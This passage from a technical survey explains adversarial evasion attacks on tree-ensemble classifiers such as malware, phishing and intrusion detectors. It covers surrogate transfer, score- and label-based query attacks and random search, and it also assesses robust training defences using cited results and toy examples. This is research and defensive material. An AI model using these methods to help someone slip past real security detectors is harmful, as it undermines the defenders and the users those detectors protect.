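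The region-based attack can still do poorly when there are few features. On HIGGS, which has only 28 features and 10.5 million training examples, its average distance was about 25 times the minimum. With 300 trees of depth 8, an input passes up to 2,400 tests on those 28 features. The resulting cells are so small that many of the useful ones contain no training examples, even when there are millions of examples.

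The original experiments with the region-based attack showed little of this weakness. Yang and colleagues compressed each image to 25 features before training and limited the trees to a depth of 5, which made the cells larger and the data less sparse. On the task of telling 1s from 7s, their attack on the random forest averaged 0.250, the same as the label-only attack.

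## Can an attacker succeed without seeing the model?

The exact and leaf-tuple attacks need every threshold and leaf value. A spammer facing a mail provider's filter doesn't have these, but can often send messages and see what happens to them. The attacker can then train a surrogate model and attack that, estimate a gradient from the detector's scores, or search using labels or random changes. All of these methods have worked against tree ensembles in experiments, although the changes they find are often much larger than necessary.

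### Attacking a surrogate

A surrogate attack uses the gradient of the attacker's own model to alter an input and relies on transfer, meaning that the altered input also fools the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained five kinds of model on the same 50,000 MNIST digits, altered test images to fool each one, and tried those images on the others. A single decision tree was the easiest target. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images, depending on which model they were altered to fool, and 87.42% of those made with logistic regression. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

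The FGSM attacks changed pixel values by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 18 times the average change the exact attack needed against boosted trees for the same digits. Without a comparison with random changes of the same size, we can't tell how much the surrogate's gradient contributed.

Trees were poorer surrogates for each other than logistic regression models were. Images altered to fool one logistic regression model also fooled another more than 94% of the time, but the rate was lower between trees trained on different parts of the data.

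An attacker without labeled data can use the target's answers as labels. Papernot and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Send the target 100 images and record the labels.
2. Train a surrogate on them.
3. Move each image a short way along the signs of the surrogate's gradient, and ask the target to label the results.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the larger set and repeat.

Each round doubles the total number of queries, so three rounds take 800 and ten take 102,400. Limiting each later round to 400 new images reduces the ten-round total to 3,600. With this limit, the neural-network surrogates matched only 48.62% of the tree's labels, compared with 77% to 83% for the other four kinds of model. The best surrogate for the tree matched 62.75% of its labels.

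The tree was the easiest model to fool by transfer and the hardest to copy. These results are compatible because the models in the transfer experiment were trained on the true labels, without querying the tree. A surrogate's gradient can point toward another class even if the surrogate often disagrees with the target. But a poor copy still makes the attack harder, since transfer improves as the surrogate learns the target's boundary more accurately, according to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018).

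### Newer transfer results

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest of 200 trees that classifies Windows programs from 30 features. Their surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's labels. It classified only 73.97% of the test files correctly, compared with 88.20% for the forest, but its gradient was still useful. The forest misclassified 52.9% of the files altered with FGSM at a budget of 0.15 standard deviations per feature. The highest rate for PGD was 45.2%, at a budget of 0.20.

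These rates include the 11.8% of files that the forest misclassifies without an attack, so FGSM added about 41 percentage points. They also include benign files that the attack caused the forest to flag, which doesn't help a malware author.

Alevcan and colleagues argue that FGSM did better because PGD's repeated steps overfit the surrogate. Their figures don't support this well. They divide each attack's success rate on the forest by its rate on the surrogate, and working backward from the results gives a surrogate rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget, although they describe it as rising. A simpler explanation is that PGD's changes were about 21% smaller in L2 distance, and smaller changes tend to cross fewer thresholds.

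In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, changes of 0.01 standard deviations, computed on a neural network, lowered a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to about 27%. The neural network was still 95.5% accurate under the same attack, so it seems unlikely that the forest failed because of a weakness the two models shared. The features included each flow's ID and timestamp, so the forest may have learned when each attack was recorded, and a slight shift in time could then change its answer.

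Comparing the attack with random noise helps separate transfer from this kind of general sensitivity. In the N-BaIoT experiment by Nassiri and colleagues, the surrogate attack evaded XGBoost 64.7% of the time with a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, while random noise succeeded 26.1% of the time. The gradient clearly helped, but noise alone would have achieved a good part of the attack's success rate.

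Tree ensembles can also serve as the surrogate. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), inputs made with XGBoost fooled LLM-based traffic classifiers an average of 50.1% of the time. Inputs made with logistic regression fooled them 50.5% of the time, so a tree surrogate had no particular advantage.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

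If the detector returns scores, the attacker can skip the surrogate and query the detector directly. ZOO uses finite differences, so one gradient estimate for d features takes d + 1 queries. NES sends many copies of the input, each with random noise added to all the features at once, and favors the noise directions that led to better scores.

NES, like ZOO, fails when its steps stay inside a cell. Suppose an attacker runs NES on the three-tree detector from (0.62, 0.30), using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The score changes only if x2 rises by 10 standard deviations, x1 falls by 12, or x2 rises by 5 while x1 falls by 7. Practically every query therefore returns 2.5, and the attacker doesn't learn which way to move.

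With a standard deviation of 0.1, many probes land in other cells. The average score around the file then has a gradient of about (5.8, −7.0), which is close in direction to the (5.23, −5.89) that a white-box attacker gets from the smoothed trees. The attacker can therefore smooth the detector by averaging over noise, without knowing its thresholds. But the attacker has to guess a suitable noise level and make many queries at every step to get a reliable average.

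### Turning labels into distances

Finite differences also fail on labels. Cheng and colleagues get around this by measuring how far the input can move in a given direction before its label changes. For a direction θ, this distance is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀,

where x₀ is the original input, y₀ is its label and f is the model's labeling function. The attacker moves outward until the label changes, then uses binary search to locate the boundary more precisely. The goal is to find the direction with the smallest g.

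The table shows g, measured in L2 distance, for several directions from the file at (0.62, 0.30). The detector stops flagging the file at the listed point, or just past it where x1 has to fall below a threshold.

| Fall in x1 : rise in x2 | Boundary point | g |
|---|---|---|
| **12 : 5** | (0.50, 0.35) | 0.130 |
| **2 : 1** | (0.50, 0.36) | 0.134 |
| **6 : 5** | (0.50, 0.40) | 0.156 |
| **1 : 1** | (0.52, 0.40) | 0.141 |
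| **7 : 10** | (0.55, 0.40) | 0.122 |
| **1 : 2** | (0.55, 0.44) | 0.157 |

The label has only two values, but g changes gradually as the direction turns. This means finite differences work on g. Cheng and colleagues estimate its gradient as

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β × u,

where u is a random direction and β is 0.005. They average 20 such estimates per step, which takes 21 distance measurements, each with its own binary search.

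Following the gradient of g can still lead to a local minimum instead of the lowest value. An attacker who starts with the 2 : 1 direction will turn toward 12 : 5 and stop at 0.130. The minimum of 0.122 lies the other way, beyond a peak of 0.156. Zhang and colleagues say label-only attacks do poorly on trees for essentially the same reason, because the attack moves along the boundary and gets stuck at a corner.

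Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on boosted trees trained with LightGBM, another boosting library. The table shows how the average L2 distance fell as the number of queries per input increased.

| Data | Short run | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HIGGS** | 0.346 (4,229 queries) | 0.218 (11,139) | 0.170 (29,598) |
| **MNIST** | 0.611 (5,125 queries) | 0.558 (11,858) | 0.551 (32,230) |

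On MNIST, nearly tripling the queries at the end reduced the distance by only about 1%. The search had mostly stalled, though not necessarily at the minimum.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) uses fewer queries by finding only the sign of each change in g, which takes a single query. The attacker turns the direction slightly, keeps the distance the same and checks the label. If the input still evades the detector, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction. In the example, the input still evades the detector when the direction turns from 1 : 1 toward 7 : 10, but not when it turns toward 6 : 5.

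HopSkipJump also uses only labels. It finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, queries the model at random points around it, and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads into the evading region. Then it steps in that direction and searches for the boundary again.

### Random search

Square Attack and Cube are random search attacks that need the model's scores but no gradient. Square Attack makes a random change to a group of features and keeps it if the loss rises. Cube, which Andriushchenko and Hein designed for tree ensembles, moves a few features to the edge of the L-infinity budget and keeps the change if the score moves toward the other class.

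Moving each feature by the full budget makes sense for trees, because shorter moves often cross no threshold. In the toy example with a budget of 0.13, a random point within the budget rarely evades the detector. But if both features move by exactly 0.13, there are only four possible results, and one of them, (0.49, 0.43), evades it. The attacker can also reach this point one feature at a time, because raising x2 alone lowers the score.

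On the boosted MNIST trees, Zhang and colleagues measured average L-infinity distances of 0.195 for Sign-OPT, 0.117 for HopSkipJump and 0.056 for Cube, compared with an average exact minimum of 0.014.

### Three attacks on the same detectors

Rajhans and Khawarev's XGBoost phishing detector looked robust under ZOO but not under Square Attack. They also ran HopSkipJump, and they used two security tasks. One data set has 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing, with 48 features each. The other, UNSW-NB15, has 82,332 network traffic records, each labeled normal or attack. For each task they trained a random forest and an XGBoost model with 200 trees each.

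They summarize the results with a robustness index:

RI = (1/ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max.

Acc(ε) is the model's accuracy under attack with an L-infinity budget of ε, and ε_max is 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The index is therefore the average accuracy over all budgets up to 0.3, approximated from ten values. If an attack has no effect, the index equals the model's ordinary accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, the index is 0.5.

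For each input and budget, ZOO used 20 × (d + 1) queries, where d is the number of features, or 980 queries on the phishing data. Square Attack used 150 queries. HopSkipJump used 8 rounds of 20 samples, plus the binary searches. Rajhans and Khawarev tested HopSkipJump on 120 inputs and the other two attacks on 300.

| Data and model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
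| **Phishing**, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| **Phishing**, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| **UNSW-NB15**, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| **UNSW-NB15**, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |

Square Attack did the most damage in every row, with far fewer queries than ZOO. It also did the most damage to both models on two further traffic data sets. Across five random seeds, XGBoost's index under ZOO and its index under Square Attack differed by an average of 0.53 to 0.58 on all four data sets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

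The table doesn't show whether forests or boosted trees are more robust overall. Under Square Attack, the forest did much better than the boosted trees on phishing data and worse on network traffic. HopSkipJump's results also varied greatly with the data. It was nearly as effective as Square Attack on a data set with 10 features, but on one with 83 features XGBoost's index was 0.894 under HopSkipJump and 0.438 under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that a boundary search with so few queries works poorly when there are many features. This is plausible, although the data sets differ in other ways too.

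### Retraining on attacked examples

Rajhans and Khawarev then tried to make the models more robust. They used Square Attack with a budget of 0.3 to alter training examples, added altered copies equal to 25% of the training set, and retrained each model. XGBoost's index under Square Attack on phishing rose from 0.372 (slightly different from the 0.362 in the main comparison) to 0.755, while its ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.001. On UNSW-NB15, the index rose from 0.184 to 0.340 for the forest and by 0.075 for XGBoost. But the forest's index on phishing fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

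How to interpret the 0.755 depends on whether Rajhans and Khawarev ran a new attack against the retrained model. If they only gave it the inputs that had fooled the old model, a high score would be weak evidence of robustness, because the new model might have different weaknesses. They never state outright that they generated new inputs, but that is the more natural reading, since they report new index values for all three attacks and define the index as accuracy under attack. XGBoost's index under ZOO on phishing also fell from 0.977 to 0.928, which is easier to explain if ZOO had searched the new model for weaknesses.

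A new run with the same 150 queries gives only an upper limit on how well the model would do against a better attack. The leaf-tuple attack took less than half a second per input on larger ensembles, so a much tougher test was feasible.

The attacks also changed each feature independently, without checking whether a real web page could have the resulting values. Many of the phishing features are yes/no questions. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations can raise a 0 to at most 0.15, which isn't a possible answer. If a threshold lies close to 0 or 1, this small change still flips the test. Retraining may only have moved such thresholds toward the middle, which would raise the index without making the detector harder for a real phisher to evade.

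### What each attack costs

The table lists what each attack needs from the target. The figures come from different experiments, so they allow only a rough comparison between attacks.

| Attack | Access | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate**, own labeled data | none | none |
| **Surrogate**, target's answers | labels | 800 to 6,400 in total for most of Papernot and colleagues' attacks |
| **ZOO** | scores | 980 per input and budget (phishing) |
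| **Square Attack** | scores | 150 per input and budget |
| **Cube** | scores | about 100 per step |
| **Cheng and colleagues** | labels | about 4,000 to 32,000 per input |
| **Sign-OPT** | labels | about 200 per step |
| **HopSkipJump** | labels | about 100 to 632 per step |

A surrogate saves queries when an attacker has many inputs to disguise, because the attacker can reuse it for all of them. The 800 queries needed for a small surrogate would be enough to run Square Attack on only five inputs at one budget. However, the attacker doesn't know whether an altered input will transfer until it reaches the real detector. A direct search checks every candidate against the detector, but it has to send hundreds or thousands of versions of the same malicious input.

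## Why do such small changes suffice, and what do gradients add?

The minimal evasion distance depends only on where a model's cells lie and which label each one gets. A search may miss a nearby evading cell, but it doesn't affect whether one exists. The training algorithm and the data must therefore explain why small changes suffice.

### Thresholds close to the data

A training algorithm scores a split by which examples fall on each side of the threshold, regardless of how far they are from it. If every example moved almost to the threshold without crossing it, the information gain would stay the same.

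Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points and two features. A threshold on the second feature classifies eight points correctly, while one on the first feature classifies only seven, so ordinary training splits on the second feature. But the points lie so close to that threshold that an attacker with a small L-infinity budget can push every correctly classified point across it, which reduces accuracy from 80% to 0. With the threshold on the first feature, accuracy stays at 70% under the same budget.

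They drew these points to explain the idea, so the drawing is not evidence about real data. A better test is whether trees become harder to evade when training takes distance into account. Zhang and colleagues ran the exact attack on boosted trees trained with and without distance-aware training on nine data sets. The average minimal L-infinity distance was larger with distance-aware training on eight of them.

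### Many small contributions to the score

In a large ensemble, crossing one nearby threshold usually doesn't change the decision, because it affects only the trees that use that threshold. The boosted model that Kantchelian and colleagues attacked had 1,000 trees and a learning rate of 0.02, which shrinks each new tree's leaf values to 2% of their fitted size. A single tree can rarely change such a model's decision.

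But the trees' outputs add up. In the three-tree detector, moving the file from (0.62, 0.30) to (0.54, 0.40) lowers Tree B's output by 2.2 and Tree C's by 2. The score starts at 2.5, so neither drop would be enough alone, but together they lower the score to −1.7.

The 1,000-tree model has up to 15,000 tests on 784 pixels, or about 19 per pixel. If the thresholds were evenly spread, changing every pixel by 0.05 would cross about 750 of them. The attacker can also choose the direction of each change so that most of the changes move the score in the same direction. Random noise raises some trees' outputs and lowers others, so much of its effect cancels out. This would explain why the surrogate attack on N-BaIoT traffic evaded XGBoost much more often than noise of the same size did.

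Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a related explanation for neural networks in 2014. In a linear model with weights w₁ to w_d, changing each feature by ε in the worst direction moves the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

If a linear model has 784 features with an average absolute weight of 0.1, changing each feature by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score moves it by about 3.9. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" suggested that neural networks are easy to evade because they behave almost linearly near any given input.

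Kantchelian and colleagues point out that boosted trees are extremely nonlinear, yet were easier to evade than the neural network in their 2016 comparison. The fully linear models in that comparison were also harder to evade than the trees. A linear approximation of a tree ensemble is flat, so under that approximation small changes would have no effect. Local linearity therefore isn't necessary for evasion, although it may still be why neural networks are vulnerable. In both trees and linear models, many small contributions add up, and that part of Goodfellow's argument carries over to trees.

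Nonlinearity alone doesn't determine whether a model is easy or hard to evade. The kernel SVM is nonlinear, like tree ensembles, but it appeared to be the hardest model to evade, which agrees with Goodfellow's own results.

### Nearby examples of opposite classes

Yang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the training data are distributed. Random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers base each prediction on training examples in the same region, so the boundary between classes can become convoluted when examples of opposite classes lie close together.

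Some vulnerability is then unavoidable. Suppose two examples with different labels are a distance of 2r apart and the model classifies both correctly. The model's prediction must change somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of them has an evading input within a distance of about r.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides data on how often this applies. It reports 258 cases in which a small change to a test input altered the decision of a boosted model for ijcnn1, a public two-class data set. Only 35 of them had training examples of both classes nearby. In 137 cases, all the nearby training examples had the same label, and the other 86 were inconclusive because there were too few examples nearby. The result depends heavily on the data, since the share of cases with both classes nearby ranged from none to all across ten models.

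The explanation also fails for handwritten digits. Images of different MNIST digits are so far apart that a model could, in principle, withstand L-infinity changes of about 0.4, almost 30 times the average minimal distance for boosted trees, but ordinary training doesn't produce such a model.

### Glitches

The paper by Chandra and colleagues is mainly about glitches, irregularities in which the output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, as one feature increases slightly. In their example, a college rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

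Formally, take three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in a single feature, with x in the middle. They form an α-glitch if the output at x is lower than at both of the others, or higher than at both, and

min(|F(x) − F(x⁻)|, |F(x) − F(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻| ≥ α.

The larger the jumps and the closer together the three inputs, the larger α can be.

The three-tree detector has no glitches, because increasing x1 never lowers the score and increasing x2 never raises it. The attacker can still evade it with a change of 0.10, so evasion doesn't require a glitch.

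Suppose the detector had a fourth tree that gives +4 if x1 is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With x2 at 0.45, the score would be 0.3 at x1 = 0.49, −1.7 at 0.52 and 0.3 again at 0.56. These three inputs form a glitch with α = 2/0.07, or about 29. An attacker who checked only 0.49 and 0.56 would see the same label twice and miss the evading inputs in between.

A glitch needs at least two thresholds on the same feature. These can be in two different trees or in a single tree that tests the feature twice along one path, although Chandra and colleagues state that they must be in different trees.

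One of their examples comes from an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast tumor is malignant. Its "mean concave points" feature measures irregularities in cell outlines, and higher values usually indicate greater risk. With the other features fixed at certain values, the model's estimate dropped sharply and then rose again within a tiny range of this feature. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

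Chandra and colleagues adapted the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues to find glitches. They searched the whole input space and found at least one glitch in each of 15 models. In 12 of those models, more than half of the features they searched had one. However, they used a low threshold, counting anything with α of at least 0.001. A jump of 0.0001 in the output over a tenth of a feature's range would meet it.

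Glitches were much rarer near real data. Around sampled test inputs for ten models, the searches found 177 glitches in total, compared with 5,440 cases in which a small change altered the decision. Three of the models had no glitches there. Most evasion near real inputs must therefore have another cause.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from parts of the input space with little training data, but they haven't tested this. Glitches are rare near real data, which fits their idea, but a search of the whole space would find more glitches anyway because it covers more inputs.

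### What a gradient contributes

A gradient can help an attacker find an evading cell by giving a direction for all the features at once, though it can't create one. Rajhans and Khawarev's results with ZOO show how much the direction matters. They measured how ZOO's changes affected XGBoost's SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its features. For tree models, these values change only when the result of some test changes. On the phishing data, the values shifted substantially but accuracy hardly fell, so ZOO was crossing thresholds, but rarely in the combinations that would flip the decision.

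Estimating derivatives for more features didn't help ZOO either. XGBoost's average accuracy under attack on the phishing data was 0.970 whether ZOO estimated them for 12% of the features or all of them.

Smoothing the trees gives the attack a much better direction, but in tests by Castiglione and colleagues, the main benefit was speed. GenAttack, which uses no gradient, usually did about as well. Square Attack also works without a gradient, and it was more effective and needed fewer queries than ZOO, which estimates one.

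The table gives more of the average L-infinity distances that Zhang and colleagues measured on boosted trees with ordinary training. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump estimate a direction from labels, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack use no gradient.

| Data | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Leaf-tuple | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer** | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
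| **Diabetes** | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| **covtype** | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| **HIGGS** | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| **webspam** | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

The leaf-tuple attack found smaller changes than Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump on all nine data sets in the study, including the three not shown here. Part of its advantage comes from having access to the trees, while the other two use only labels. Cube also has an advantage because it uses scores, but it still did worst on breast cancer, where its changes were more than twice the minimum. Because of these differences in access, the table doesn't isolate the effect of using a gradient, but it shows that an attacker can get close to the minimum without one.

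Gradient-free attacks can also be fast. On Fashion-MNIST, the leaf-tuple attack took less than a tenth as long per image as Sign-OPT. Without a direct comparison, it isn't clear whether gradient descent on smoothed trees would be even faster.

### The claim that flat scores protect trees

The missing gradient stops an attacker who only runs FGSM or PGD on the original trees. Several papers go further and treat it as a defense.

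*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) replaces the last few layers of a neural network with random forests, on the grounds that an attacker then can't compute or approximate the gradient. The paper acknowledges that gradient attacks can succeed if the attacker finds a good approximation. A smoothed copy of the forests provides one. The attacker could connect it to the network's remaining layers and compute a gradient through both. Castiglione and colleagues tested only ordinary tree ensembles, so how well this would work on a hybrid is an open question.

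The theorem in *Soft Learning* covers only changes that stay within a cell. A tree ensemble's output is constant within a cell, so these changes have no effect on it however the attacker chose them, and the zero gradient adds no further protection.

*REGroup* (2020) proposes a defense for image classifiers and also tests it with gradient-free attacks to check that the defense doesn't merely mask the gradient.

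*SHIELD-IDS* doesn't include a comparable test for its boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM, although it counts their lack of gradients as protection. The full defense combines them with four other classifiers, screens out unusual inputs, smooths the features and takes a majority vote. In the experiments, FGSM targeted the neural network and ZOO targeted the random forest. No attack was designed for trees or targeted XGBoost or LightGBM, and the paper doesn't report their individual accuracy under attack. It leaves attacks tailored to the defense to future work.

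The results give little support to the claim. On CIC-IDS-2017, the random forest's accuracy fell from 99.55% on clean data to 79.5% under attack, even though its score is also constant within each cell. The full defense reached 84.5%, but an undefended SVM (86.5%) and undefended logistic regression (86.0%) did better.

Even these figures are hard to interpret. Logistic regression was only 69.4% accurate on clean data, so the attacked sample probably had a different mix of traffic from the clean test set. The SVM's precision, recall and F1 score exactly match those from giving every record the same label in a sample where 86.5% of records have that label. If the SVM did label every record the same way, a detector that ignored its input would have outperformed the full defense.

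## Can training make tree ensembles harder to evade?

Ordinary training ignores how close the examples are to a threshold, whereas robust training accounts for the changes an attacker could make. Researchers have built this into the training examples, the choice of splits, the leaf values and the loss. The minimal evasion distance usually grows, but the gain ranges from almost nothing to a factor of about 20.

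### Adding evading examples at every round

Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted digit classifier by training it on its own mistakes. In each round, their method, adversarial boosting, does the following:

1. It takes every original training image and changes up to 28 pixels, using symbolic prediction to push the current model's score as far as possible toward the wrong class.
2. It adds the altered images to the originals, with their correct labels.
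3. It fits the next tree to this combined set, then discards the altered images.

The limit of 28 pixels is the length of the image's diagonal, and changing that few pixels can't make a handwritten 2 look like a 6. With 11,876 training images and 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at once.

The trees needed a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4 to reach an acceptable error rate. The test error fell from 0.25% to 0.20%, a difference of one image out of 1,990. Under L0, the hardened model became more robust than the kernel SVM, which had been the hardest model to evade. But under L1, L2 and L-infinity, it was easier to evade than the original trees.

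The hardened model's loss of robustness under L1, L2 and L-infinity is better established than its gain under L0. The solver couldn't finish on this model even after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues stopped it after an hour and used the best evading input it had found. That input's distance is only an upper bound on the minimum. The true distances may be smaller, which would reduce the L0 gain and increase the other losses.

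Chen and colleagues suggest that the early trees cause the problem. An evading image from round 800 affects only the trees added after it, so the first few trees, which were trained on hardly any useful attacks, remain in the final model as a weak point. In a neural network, by contrast, each new example can change the whole model.

A simpler explanation is that the method trained against the wrong attack. It used images with a few pixels changed by any amount, while an L-infinity attack changes many pixels slightly. The deeper trees may also have contributed, since a tree of depth 6 can have 63 tests, compared with 15 at depth 4. But depth alone can't explain the result, because Chen and colleagues later used a different method to train 1,000 trees of depth 6 for the same task, and these were much harder to evade under L-infinity.

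### Splits with the best worst case

That method, robust splitting, changes how the training algorithm compares thresholds. Let S(j, η, I) be the ordinary score of a split on feature j at threshold η, where I is the set of training examples at the node. Chen and colleagues replace it with the lowest score that an attacker could cause:

RS(j, η, I) = min S(j, η, I′),

where I′ can be any version of the training set in which each example has moved by at most ε in L-infinity distance. The algorithm then picks the feature and threshold with the highest RS. This is a max-min problem, because training maximizes a score that the imagined attacker minimizes.

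A split tests one feature, so changing the others has no effect on it. Only examples within ε of the threshold can switch sides. Chen and colleagues call these the ambiguity set. If it contains 30 examples, there are about a billion ways to assign them to the two sides, and the algorithm would have to search them all for every candidate threshold at every node.

They therefore approximate the minimum. For single trees that use information gain, the attacker does the most damage by making the shares of malicious and benign examples that go left as close as possible, since a split with equal shares gives no information about the class. Finding such an assignment takes time proportional to |I|, the number of examples at the node, so choosing one split takes O(d |I|²) time for d features. For the 10.5 million training examples in HIGGS, the first split alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps.

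The version for boosted trees is much faster because it checks only four cases: the examples in the ambiguity set all stay where they are, all move right, all move left, or all switch sides. This adds only a constant amount of work per candidate threshold. Vos and Verwer later designed the GROOT algorithm to speed up robust splitting.

Here is how the four cases can change the choice. The score that XGBoost uses for a split is

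S = ½ [G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − G² / (H + λ)] − γ,

where G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives at the node, L and R mark its left and right branches, and λ and γ are penalties. Suppose a node has four malicious and four benign examples with labels of +1 and −1, a current score of 0 for each, half the squared error as the loss, and no penalties. A threshold on x1 separates the classes perfectly, but two examples of each class lie within ε of it. A threshold on x2 puts one benign example on the malicious side, but no example is within ε.

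| Case | Split on x1 | Split on x2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody moves** | 4 | 2.4 |
| **Ambiguity set moves right** | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| **Ambiguity set moves left** | 1.33 | 2.4 |
| **Ambiguity set switches sides** | 0 | 2.4 |

Ordinary training picks x1, because 4 is more than 2.4. Robust splitting compares the worst cases, 0 and 2.4, and picks x2.

An attacker might do more damage than in any of the four cases by moving only some of the examples, so the approximation can make a split look safer than it is.

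### Exact distances before and after

Zhang and colleagues ran the exact attack on ordinary and robustly split boosted trees that Chen and colleagues had released in their code repository. The table gives the average minimal L-infinity distance for each kind of model. The ε values and accuracies are those Chen and colleagues report.

| Data | ε in training | Ordinary trees | Robust trees | Accuracy, ordinary → robust |
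|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breast cancer** | 0.3 | 0.222 | 0.415 | 96.4% → 97.8% |
| **Diabetes** | 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.121 | 77.3% → 78.6% |
| **ijcnn1** | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 98.0% → 95.9% |
| **MNIST** | 0.3 | 0.014 | 0.278 | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| **MNIST**, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.317 | 99.8% → 99.7% |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.078 | 90.3% → 90.3% |
| **webspam** | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 99.2% → 98.3% |
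| **covtype** | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.044 | 87.7% → 84.7% |
| **HIGGS** | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 76.0% → 70.9% |

The distances are averages over up to 500 test inputs, or 50 where the solver was very slow (MNIST with ten digits, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS). Zhang and colleagues also tested the robust models on samples of up to 5,000 inputs. Most averages hardly changed (0.270 on MNIST, 0.015 on webspam and 0.009 on HIGGS). On ijcnn1, however, the robust model averaged only 0.022, which would make it easier to evade than the ordinary model at 0.031.

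That comparison is misleading because the two averages cover different inputs. With 500 inputs for each model, the average distance rises from 0.031 to 0.036, and Chen and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 0.031 to 0.037. Robust splitting probably helped a little on ijcnn1, but the average depends so much on the sample that a gain this small is uncertain.

The factor is about 20 on MNIST and about 17 on webspam. But an attacker can still evade the webspam model by changing each feature by an average of at most 1.4% of its range, compared with 28% for MNIST. The large gain on MNIST is consistent with images of different digits being far apart, which leaves plenty of room to move thresholds away from the data. On HIGGS, the ordinary model misclassifies almost a quarter of the inputs, so the classes probably overlap and there may be little room to move the thresholds.

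Robust splitting also avoided the trade-off seen in adversarial boosting, at least on the same task of telling 2s from 6s. The minimal L1 distance rose from 0.568 to 1.78 and the L2 distance from 0.183 to 0.803, even though training considered only L-infinity changes. Zhang and colleagues give no L0 distances, so L0 robustness could still have fallen.

Weaker attacks can greatly underestimate how much training helped. Under the label-only attack by Cheng and colleagues, the average distance on MNIST rose from 0.072 for the ordinary trees to 0.373 for the robust model, a factor of about 5. The attack overestimated the distance for both models, but its error was proportionally much larger for the ordinary trees.

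The fast leaf-tuple attack came closer to the minimum distance on robust models than on ordinary ones. Its average distance on robust models was at most 26% above the minimum for all nine data sets, but on the ordinary models for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it was about twice the minimum.

### The cost in accuracy

A small drop in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. The error rate doubled on ijcnn1 and rose from 0.8% to 1.7% on webspam, or from about 400 to 850 mistakes on the 50,000 test pages. Accuracy fell most on cod-rna, the genetics data, from 96.5% to 88.0%, while the exact minimal distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054.

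Chen and colleagues trained the cod-rna model with an ε of 0.2. Andriushchenko and Hein's exact results show that changes of 0.025 already flip about a third of an ordinary model's correct predictions on this data, so an ε eight times that size may have been too large. A smaller value would probably have reduced accuracy less.

The average distances also leave out inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack, so a model could look more robust simply because it now gets the difficult inputs wrong. If each misclassified input counts as a distance of 0, the improvement on cod-rna falls from a factor of 1.59 to about 1.45, so most of the gain remains.

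On breast cancer and diabetes, accuracy rose by only two test inputs each. Chen and colleagues saw a larger gain for a single tree on ionosphere, a small radar data set, where accuracy rose from 92.9% to 98.6%, or four more correct answers out of 70. They suggest that keeping thresholds away from the data also protects against random noise, and that the more cautious splits may reduce overfitting. On diabetes, however, the robust single tree was less accurate than the ordinary one (68.8%, compared with 74.7%).

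Deeper trees can recover some of the lost accuracy. Chen and colleagues increased the depth on three data sets, from 6 to 8 on breast cancer, from 4 to 5 on cod-rna and from 4 to 6 for the 2s and 6s. More trees can also help. On MNIST, the robust model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one with 20 trees, but it caught up as boosting added more.

### Why training with ε doesn't guarantee a distance of ε

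In seven of the nine rows of the table of distances, the robust model's average distance is below the ε used in training, although only slightly for MNIST with ten digits. On HIGGS it is less than a fifth of ε. Training with an ε of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that the finished model withstands changes of 0.05.

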